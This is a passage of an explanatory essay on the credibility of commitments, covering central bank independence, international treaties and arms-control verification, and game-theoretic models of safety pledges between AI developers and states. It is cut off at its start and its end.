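| Who decides | Average inflation | Rise in unemployment after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
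|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 4% | 1 point | 34 |
| The conservative banker | 1% | 1.6 points | 19.7 |
| Nobody: a fixed rule of zero inflation | 0% | 2 points | 20 |
| A perfect rule that allows for each shock | 0% | 1 point | 18 |

The banker does slightly better than the fixed rule because she still acts to reduce unemployment after a bad shock. If shocks were half as large, the fixed rule would do better, with a loss of 17 compared with 17.7 for the banker. The perfect rule does better than both, but it requires someone to write down in advance how policy should respond to every shock, and everyone else to agree afterwards which shock occurred.

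Under delegation, the government has to promise not to replace or bully the central banker, instead of promising low inflation. That may be easier to believe, since the public can see a dismissal more easily than a slight loosening of policy. But a government that wants lower interest rates has the same motive to break either promise.

### What happened to inflation

In early comparisons between countries, inflation was lower where the law gave the central bank more independence. But low inflation and central bank independence could have the same cause. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 may have both wanted an independent central bank and punished any government that let prices rise. In that case, a country without their dislike of inflation would gain little by copying their law. Bolhuis and colleagues argue more generally that legal independence changes so rarely within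 a country that researchers mostly compare countries that also differ in culture, politics and economic conditions.

Changes over time offer a better test. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), a European Central Bank study found that a reform of average size between 1990 and 2020 raised credibility by 6 percent after ten years. The study measured credibility by how close inflation came to its official target, so inflation that landed near the target by luck counted as credibility. The study also called the effect causal, but a government that passes such a reform may already have decided to fight inflation in other ways.

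Bolhuis and colleagues studied changes of central bank governor rather than central bank laws. They collected 132 changes in 28 countries from 2000 to 2024, and their sample included the European Central Bank. They used news reports to identify political changes, such as those in which a government forced out a governor or appointed an ally. They then compared what followed these changes with what happened elsewhere, allowing for earlier economic trends.

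After a political change of governor, short-term interest rates fell and both actual and expected inflation rose. If the new governor also held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to coordinate policy with the government's budget, long-term inflation expectations rose by 1 percentage point more over two years than in a comparison group. Expectations did not move this way after political appointments of orthodox governors.

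This is the best answer so far to the objection about public attitudes, because a nation's dislike of inflation is unlikely to change in the month that a governor leaves. The evidence still has weaknesses. Political changes of governor were concentrated in a handful of countries, and the researchers had to use judgment to identify them. They cited India's 2016 change as a less clear case, which they counted as political because it followed public attacks on the governor, Raghuram Rajan. A government that replaces a governor may also change other policies, although Bolhuis and colleagues found that expectations of looser budgets did not explain their results.

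They also found that economic growth rose for a time after political changes, which fits Kydland and Prescott's account of why governments are tempted to break their promises. The economist Thomas Drechsel studied US presidents' pressure on the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. According to investingLive's *White House pressure on the Fed risks stoking inflation and hurting markets*, his work shows inflation rising persistently with no matching gain in output, which often fell. The two studies agree about inflation but differ on whether a government gets even a brief benefit from breaking its promise.

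Legal reforms have mostly increased central bank independence. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central bank independence*, cite a count of 35 reforms after 2016 that increased it and 7 that reduced it, though they also cite research that finds many reversals in particular regions. But legal protection does not stop politicians from trying to influence policy. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* cites a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, which found that about a tenth faced political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal protection. It also describes a "seesaw effect", in which a government grants independence by law and then takes back control through its appointments.

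The dispute became more urgent when US authorities opened a criminal investigation into Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve. Capital Economics, which published *How crucial is central bank independence?* (2025), responded by pointing to its earlier conclusion that economists had often overstated the evidence for independence. It still expected sustained political interference to be harmful. These views are compatible because a law may do little to create a commitment to low inflation where none exists, while an open attack on the central bank can still convince people that an existing commitment is over.

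### Leaving a way out

Nobody can revise an unbreakable promise when the facts change. If the seller in Schelling's example really can't accept less than $17,000, the buyer's bet prevents a sale that would have left them $3,000 better off together. A bond can be too large for the same reason. If Williamson's buyer had to forfeit 35 instead of 15, he would take every part he had ordered, including one worth 5 to him that cost 20 to make, and his average gain would fall from 17 to 15. The zero-inflation rule prevents a country from using a little inflation to soften a rise in unemployment.

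An escape clause deals with this by stating in advance when the promisor may depart from the promise. Kydland and Prescott allowed for one when they suggested making policy rules hard to change "in all but emergency situations". The difficulty is stopping the promisor from calling every year an emergency. Suppose it would gain 10 by breaking the promise in an ordinary year and 100 in a real emergency. If it loses 30 each time it uses the clause, it will do so only in an emergency. If it loses 5, it will use the clause every year and the promise is worthless. If it loses 200, it won't use the clause even in an emergency.

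An escape clause makes a promise somewhat less credible, even if the government uses it honestly. Suppose a government keeps inflation at zero except in an emergency, which comes one year in ten and brings 7 percent inflation. People who can't tell in advance which kind of year it will be will expect 0.7 percent inflation each year. In the nine ordinary years inflation is therefore lower than they expected, so in the model above, keeping the freedom to respond to emergencies leaves unemployment 0.7 points above its natural rate in those years.

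Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment, since the other side will look for any loophole. A clause that depends on a visible event, such as a fall in output of more than 5 percent, is harder to abuse than one that depends on what the government considers serious, but it will miss emergencies its drafters did not foresee. Giving the decision to an independent body allows for the unexpected, but then something must prevent the promisor from controlling that body.

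Another solution is to let the promisor leave at any time if it pays for the harm this causes. With Williamson's hostage of 15, for example, the buyer can cancel if he covers the cost of the machine. A rule can also limit an action without banning it. *The Ransom Cap* (Dewan 2026) studies a rule in the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, that forbids a community to ransom captives for more than their value. High ransoms encourage kidnappers to take more people, but a total ban on ransoms would abandon those already in captivity. In Dewan's model, the community does best by capping what it will pay.

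Schelling also suggested dividing a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, then once one has given, the other may cheat. If they take turns making small gifts, neither risks more than one gift at a time, and either can stop if circumstances change. But some promises can't be divided. A kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner has to do it all at once, and then has only the prisoner's word that he won't go to the police. Schelling thought the prisoner might have to confess to something shameful first, so that the kidnapper would hold that secret as a hostage.

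## Agreements between states with no enforcer above them

Schelling's house buyer could commit himself because a court would enforce his contract. Governments that sign a treaty have no court above them that can force them to pay a penalty for breaking it. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its authority, and it has no police to enforce its judgments. A treaty therefore holds, much like a bargain between merchants from distant cities, when each side expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

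### What a treaty breaker loses

When a state breaks an agreement, its most direct loss is the other side's compliance. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) gives the example of two rivals that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's in return. This kind of reciprocity fails when retaliation would mostly hurt the country that retaliates. With human rights treaties, for example, no government responds to another's breach by mistreating its own citizens.

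A state that cheats one government may also lose its reputation with others. Downs and Jones call reputation the linchpin of the leading theory of cooperation without central enforcement, and trace its rise partly to the article by Milgrom and colleagues on medieval merchants. But a state has many kinds of dealings, and others can judge each kind separately. For example, lenders know that a government that hides missiles may still repay its loans.

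A government that breaks a treaty can also be punished at home. Where the treaty is part of national law, companies and citizens can sue the government in its own courts. Voters may also turn on a leader who breaks a public promise. But lawsuits don't restrain a government that ignores its judges, and voters are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a treaty they want to end.

States can also tie one agreement to another. Suppose a country would gain 50 by overfishing, and the future cooperation on fishing it would lose is worth only 30 to it, so it will overfish. If its neighbours would also end a trade agreement worth 40 to it, it would lose 70, so it keeps to its quota. This works only if the country would gain much less by cheating on trade than the trade agreement is worth to it. If it could gain 35 by cheating on trade, it would break both agreements at once, gaining 85 and losing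 70.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Keohane explained why states set up international institutions that can't coerce them. He built on Coase's work on the costs of bargaining. These costs are high between governments, and each government knows little about what the others are doing. Institutions help by defining in advance what counts as cheating and by collecting reports on who has complied. They also bring the same governments together repeatedly to negotiate on many subjects, so each has more to lose by cheating. In the inequality G ≤ p × (L + F), institutions raise the chance of detection, p, and the value of future cooperation, L. The Law Merchant helped traders in a similar way by keeping a record of unpaid judgments.

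### Too strong to trust

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight when war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers was the shifting-power problem, which better information does not solve. A state that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength.

Suppose two states dispute land that yields 100 a year. If they fought this year, the rising state would have a 30 percent chance of winning. From next year on, its chance would be 80 percent. The winner would keep all the land for good, and a war would cost each side 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the land is worth 1,000 today.

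If they fight now, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = 600, and the rising state can expect 200. Both would prefer a permanent division that gives the declining state 65 a year, which would be worth 650 to it and 350 to the rising state.

The rising state would not keep to this division next year. By then the declining state could expect only 100 from a war, so it would accept as little as 10 a year, and the rising state would demand the other 90. Even if the rising state hands over the full 100 this year, peace is worth only 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190 to the declining state. War now is worth 600, so the declining state attacks.

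In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining state's cost of war, in years of income from the land. In the example, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01.

Both states have judged each other's strength and intentions correctly. The declining state fears the terms it would have to accept in peace, rather than a later attack.

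Patience helped Ann and Ben, but here it can lead to war. If the declining state were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5, war now would be worth only 40 to it, less than the 100 it could receive this year for keeping the peace. Tingley likewise finds that when bargaining strength is shifting, a greater chance of continued dealings makes war more likely.

The speed of the change also matters, because the rising state has only one year to make concessions that would keep its rival from attacking. If its chance of victory instead rose from 30 to 80 percent in suitable steps over eight years, it could make new concessions each year, and the declining state would never do better by attacking. A rising state can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some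 too, as an example of this.

Fearon's main historical example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Russia might have liked to promise not to use it to press Austria in the Balkans. Nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was hardly worth making. Fearon does not claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and fear of Russia's future strength made them more willing to risk war.

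The same reasoning applies when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism is at work in these cases and in those where a state attacks to gain the advantage of striking first.

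### Patient states bargain harder

Even when power is stable, states have to agree on terms before they can keep them. Fearon's 1998 article models both steps together. Two states choose between two deals. Each prefers either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, so each waits for the other to give way. Once one does, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both can cheat.

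The second stage works much as it did for the farmers. A state earns z a year under the deal, earns a while it cheats unnoticed, and loses c a year after the deal collapses. It discounts the future at a rate r, and the other side needs a time Δ to notice cheating and respond. The state keeps the deal if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

Take a = 10, c = 5 and z = 0.5. If the state discounts the future at 10 percent a year, its partner has about four and a half years to catch it cheating. At 50 percent, its partner has 11 months. Agreements between patient states can therefore work with slower monitoring.

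But patience also makes it more worthwhile to hold out for better terms. In an example of Fearon's, the worse deal leaves each state 5 a year better off than no deal, and the better one leaves it 6 better off. At a discount rate of 10 percent, an extra 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. Holding out costs 5 a year, so it just pays if the other side gives way at a rate of 0.5 a year. When both sides bargain like this, their combined rate is 1 a year. A lower discount rate makes the prize larger without making the wait more expensive, so both hold out for longer:

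| Discount rate | Average wait for an agreement | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 5 years | 18% |

The 63 percent is Fearon's figure, and the other figures follow from his formula. They all describe the model's slowest equilibrium. In other equilibria, one side may give way at once. If the states can propose compromises, the delay sometimes disappears. The model shows that patience can delay an agreement, but not that it usually does.

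Fearon found some support in studies of negotiations, where governments argued more about terms than about cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for instance, found little fear of broken promises at the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. But this evidence can mislead, because governments that expect the other side to cheat have no reason to negotiate seriously. A researcher who studies only serious negotiations will therefore rarely see the cases where fear of cheating was the obstacle.

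### Do signatures change anything?

States usually keep their treaties, but scholars disagree about what this shows. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought that writers on cooperation overemphasized deliberate cheating, and others in what became known as the managerial school argued that enforcement had done little to produce this compliance. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was generally good, but argued that this was often because treaties required states to do little more than they would have done anyway.

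Suppose each side could gain 5 by cheating on a modest arms treaty but would lose future cooperation worth 20. A more ambitious treaty would bring cooperation worth 100, but one side could gain 150 by cheating, so the treaty would need a penalty of at least 50. Without penalties, the two governments can sign only the modest treaty, and both will comply fully. An observer who saw no cheating and no punishment might wrongly conclude that treaties don't need penalties.

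Testing whether a commitment changes behaviour requires knowing what states would have done without it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an unusually good case for studying this. Article VIII of its founding treaty forbids governments from restricting payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. New members can keep their existing restrictions for as long as they like and choose when to accept Article VIII. Once they accept it, they can't withdraw the commitment.

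The political scientist Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared committed and uncommitted members using about 3,100 yearly observations from 133 countries. She used a logit model to estimate how various conditions change the odds that a country restricts payments in a given year. She controlled for economic growth, currency reserves, the balance of payments, swings in trade prices, borrowing from the IMF, and the time since the country last had restrictions.

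A country that had not accepted Article VIII had an estimated 87 percent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 percent for a country in the same circumstances that had accepted it. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had lifted its restrictions. By the fifth year it had shrunk to about 2 points, because few countries in either group were bringing restrictions back.

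Simmons attributed compliance more to reputation with investors than to pressure from the IMF. The IMF rarely punished anyone, and its borrowers were more likely to have restrictions. Her results also bear on whether governments face punishment at home. Among committed countries, moving from a low to a high score for the rule of law cut the chance of a violation by 45 percentage points, while democracy made no clear difference. The rule-of-law score came from a firm that rated countries for investors, so it may partly reflect how safe a country's economic policies already looked.

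Simmons acknowledged that her comparison is weakened by the fact that countries choose whether to commit. Suppose cautious governments restrict payments in 30 percent of years and reckless ones in 80 percent, whether or not they accept Article VIII. If nine in ten of the governments that accept it are cautious, and nine in ten of the others are reckless, the first group will restrict payments in 35 percent of years and the second in 75 percent. Accepting the article would appear to reduce restrictions by 40 percentage points even though it had no effect. Simmons controlled for differences that appear in economic statistics, but those statistics do not measure a finance minister's private determination to avoid restrictions.

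Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, revisited the IMF case with a statistical model that tried to account for such unobserved differences. She concluded that these differences explained much of the good behaviour and that the commitment itself had little effect. On this view, Article VIII mostly screened countries, attracting those already likely to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. They objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the unobserved factors were distributed. They then matched committed countries with similar uncommitted ones and found an effect close to the one Simmons had reported.

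Neither side has settled the question. Matching can pair countries only on what researchers have recorded, so it can't rule out von Stein's explanation, while her own estimate is reliable only if its assumptions hold. The strong effect in the early years is consistent with both explanations, since a newly determined government would produce the same pattern. An investor can still rely on a commitment that only screens, because it identifies the governments that are likely to keep their promises, but screening is much less useful to someone who wants a treaty to restrain a government that would otherwise misbehave.

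### What else the inspectors see

Arms treaties are meant for governments of that second kind. Inspections can reveal whether these governments are cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that they often create a new danger, because the same information may also help an attacker.

In their model, one state can arm in secret. The other can monitor it and respond by attacking or building up its own forces. Suppose an attempt to arm costs 2 and succeeds one time in five. Success leaves the arming state 60 better off than if the deal collapsed. Before counting the loss of the deal, the expected gain from an attempt is 0.2 × 60 − 2 = 10. Keeping the deal is worth up to 20, which the state loses if the attempt succeeds or if monitors detect a failed attempt. If they detect failed attempts with probability τ, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 20, which matches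 or exceeds the expected gain when τ is at least 0.375.

The monitors therefore need enough access to catch three in eight failed attempts. Suppose that if τ exceeded 0.5, they would learn so much about the country's defences that their own government would rather attack than keep the deal. A deal is then possible at any level of access between 0.375 and 0.5. If the limit were 0.3, no level of access would work. Without the danger of attack, a deal would always be possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat, because the parties could keep adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

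The problem is worst when a government keeps its other secrets in the places that inspectors need to visit. Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's examples. By 1996 it had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors wanted access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived, and to the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and was also in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he and his officials worried about this danger. American leaders thought the obstruction meant he was hiding weapons, which contributed to their decision to invade in 2003.

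The great powers met the same difficulty between the world wars. Treaties signed in Washington and London limited large warships without inspections, since spies could hardly miss a battleship under construction. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. France wanted inspections to watch Germany. Britain resisted them, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

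In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces. They agreed to one in the later SALT I talks, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The fear of inspectors arose somewhere in those rivalries, but it may not have caused that much spending. Their evidence for the fear is good, because it comes largely from what officials wrote and said in private. It is less clear that removing the fear would have produced agreements. A government that wanted Saddam gone might have kept up the pressure even after inspectors cleared him.

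Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extended the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. Limits are hardest to agree on when the two uses look alike and the technology has spread throughout the economy. Proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) also have to take this into account.

### Three treaties

Three well-known treaties relied on very different ways of catching and punishing violators:

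| Treaty | How others can catch a violator | What a violator can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Reports from governments, and samples of the air | Trade in the banned chemicals, and aid for replacing them |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Inspections until 2001, then satellites and spies | The other side's restraint |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Spies and defectors | Its reputation |

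The Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Reciprocity alone would have been a poor threat, because a country that made more CFCs in retaliation would have damaged its own protection from the sun. Members instead restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The restrictions did members little harm, and countries that stayed out lost more trading partners as more countries joined. In 1990 the members set up a fund to help pay for developing countries' switch to substitutes, which reduced their reason to cheat.

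Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. Some of the treaty's success fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, since rich countries expected large health benefits and chemical companies were already working on substitutes. The trade restrictions and payments probably mattered most for poorer countries, which had less reason to act on their own.

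The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, which the United States and the Soviet Union carried on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. In the second round of talks, they proposed continuous monitoring of a single missile factory. A sensor there could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had decided that its generals objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

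Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds, so the new inspection plan may not deserve all the credit. According to the New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political changes such as a new leader can themselves open the way to arms control.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended ten years later, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had detected the missile without inspectors, so the treaty did not fail for lack of detection. The only penalty available was ending an agreement that both governments had come to value less, partly because China had never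 joined and had built many missiles of the kind it banned.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is typically slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal fit that complaint. But leaving earlier would have freed Russia to deploy the missile openly, which is a separate reason for delay.

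The Biological Weapons Convention banned a class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

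The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention, so its compliance is weak evidence that the treaty worked. The convention failed to restrain the member that most wanted the weapons. Later negotiators tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and could expose the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against germ warfare. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspections would have provided too little transparency while still revealing enough to threaten security.

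### After New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, came closer to solving that problem. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that the Biden administration extended the treaty unconditionally for five years in 2021. Some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating in good faith about weapons the treaty left out.

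Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty allowed no second extension, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Any restraint the two countries now show rests on reciprocity and on what each can see for itself. Each can still count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but can't see how many warheads a missile carries.

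## Why promises about AI development are hard to keep

When a company or government promises to hold back its AI development, rivals have to trust it about work done inside data centres, whereas the United States and Russia can count each other's missile silos. The promise might be not to train a more capable model for a year, or to finish certain safety tests before starting on the next model. People want such promises because they fear that a developer in a hurry will neglect safety and cause a disaster, or that one developer will get so far ahead that nobody can restrain it.

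The main parties are the US and Chinese governments and the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### What a cheat gains and risks

In the inequality G ≤ p × (L + F), G is now what a developer gains from a secret lead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual advantages of arriving first. A company can win customers who then find it hard to switch, and it can take scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. A sudden leap that put one company's tools for cyberattack and defence a decade ahead of everyone else's, for example, would be worth far more. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, so Askell and colleagues allowed that being first might bring little advantage.

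The chance of detection, p, is low because rivals can test a model once it is on sale but can't see one that its developer uses only internally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also encourages secrecy, which would lower p just when the temptation to cheat is strongest.

The penalty, F, is limited because a court can't collect more than a company owns, so the company has too little reason to worry about a disaster that would cost more than that. It may also be able to move abroad to escape national rules. Drug companies want to be first too, but Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason these companies don't neglect safety in the same way is that regulators, courts and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for them. Governments have no court above them to impose a penalty.

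### A race that somebody might win

A developer that cheats loses future cooperation, but that loss, L, is small if the race may soon be over. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that don't come from a published model, that a pact is worth 1 per period to each of two developers. Breaking it brings a one-time gain of 4, the other side always notices, and there is no other penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost cooperation is worth 0.9/0.1 = 9, more than the gain of 4, so both keep the pact.

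Now suppose that each period also brings a 20 percent chance that one side wins for good, perhaps by building a system that makes its rival irrelevant. A win would end cooperation, so the effective discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the future is worth only 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6. The pact fails even though the developers are as patient as before, just as the king's promises lost their value when a war put his throne at risk.

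In this example, the pact survives without a penalty only if the chance of a final victory is at most one in nine per period. If the chance is 20 percent, a fine of about 1.4 is enough when every breach is detected, but the fine has to be about 5.4 when only half are.

The example favors the pact by assuming that cheating does not make the side that cheats more likely to win in the end. If it does, G is larger, and the side that expects to fall behind has the same reason to distrust promises as the declining state in Fearon's model.

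But a pact can also make itself easier to keep by slowing the race. If it cuts the chance of a final victory from 20 to 10 percent, the future is worth 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, and both sides keep the pact. A weak pact that doesn't slow the race could therefore be harder to keep than a strong one. The strong pact loses this advantage if it also makes cheating more rewarding, as ambitious treaties tend to do.

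### More rivals, more hostility, more knowledge

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of why developers might neglect safety even though a disaster would hurt them too. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

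A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

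s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety falls as rivals become more numerous or more hostile, and rises when skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
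|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The effect of hostility holds throughout the model, but the effect of the number of teams has an exception. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and more competitors make a weak team less likely to win. Later work supports the general pattern. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

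In the last column, teams that can see a close rival behind them take more risks to stay ahead. This seems to count against openness, but the model leaves out the reason promises need openness, which is to help teams catch cheats. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do, so knowing about its rivals can only lead it to take more risks.

### Promises that developers can refuse

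*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to a model of a race between two developers. In each round, each developer works either safely or unsafely, and unsafe work is faster and costs less. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they tie. A developer that worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

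If the prize is worth an average of 100 per round when the work is done safely, and unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, then the prize is worth roughly 150 per round when the work is done unsafely, because it arrives sooner.

| | 50% risk of disaster | 70% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both work safely | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one works safely | 0 for the safe one, 75 for the other | 0 for the safe one, 45 for the other |
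| Both work unsafely | 37.5 each | 22.5 each |

At a 50 percent risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma like the farmers'. At 70 percent, a developer whose rival works safely does better by working safely too, because it gets 50 instead of 45. But if its rival works unsafely, a careful developer will never finish first, so it also works unsafely. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will work safely if it is sure the other will.

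Han and colleagues simulated a population of a hundred developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. With these numbers, unsafe work spreads whenever the risk of disaster is below about 78 percent, even though any two developers would both be better off working safely when it is above 33 percent. Below 33 percent, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so Han and colleagues count unsafe work as good for society. This assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurt the public, safe work would be better for society even at much lower risks.

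In the model, two developers can promise each other to work safely. A developer may refuse and take risks without punishment, but those who favour the agreement won't work safely against a developer who refuses, so it can't profit from a careful rival. If a developer promises and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down.

Punishing only developers that broke a voluntary promise worked better in the simulations than punishing everyone who worked unsafely. Where the risk was low, punishing everyone suppressed fast development that Han and colleagues considered worthwhile, whereas under the voluntary system fast developers could avoid punishment by not signing. Where the risk was higher, developers that made the promise, kept it and punished cheats came to dominate. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cheated.

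The result supports voluntary pledges, but only if someone can detect and punish a breach. In the model, a partner notices unsafe work after one round and can directly slow down the developer responsible. Han and colleagues suggest that companies could use legal contracts for this. Developers in the model also learn by watching many others succeed and fail, but a handful of frontier developers may not get that chance before a disaster.

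### When both would rather hold back

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be an assurance game. A government would have reason to race only if it expected superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would be catastrophic if its builders lost control of it. A rival that saw it being built might attack first, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government. If both countries understand this, each prefers that neither build it.

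In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better if q is above 1/9. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, mutual restraint would still be the best outcome for both, but q would have to be above 1/2. Calling the race an assurance game therefore doesn't show that trust will be easy to establish.

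Askell and colleagues described a race to the bottom on safety with a single bad equilibrium, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance game. But the five conditions they thought would help companies cooperate would also help in an assurance game. One is trust between companies, which corresponds to q. The other four correspond to the payoffs: a large gain from cooperating together, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats alone, and a heavy loss if all of them cheat.

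A country can prefer mutual restraint and still race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is 90 percent sure it could control a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. If an agreement lowered its 20 percent estimate to 5 percent, it would hold back instead. Setting e = 1 in the model of Armstrong and colleagues likewise assumes that a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe.

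*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also disputes the prisoner's dilemma view, adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. There is some evidence that people respond to each other this way. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. But players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma also respond to each other, so this doesn't show whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a different game.

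### How much risk makes restraint possible

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when each kind of game arises. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms can go. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits may strike at any moment.

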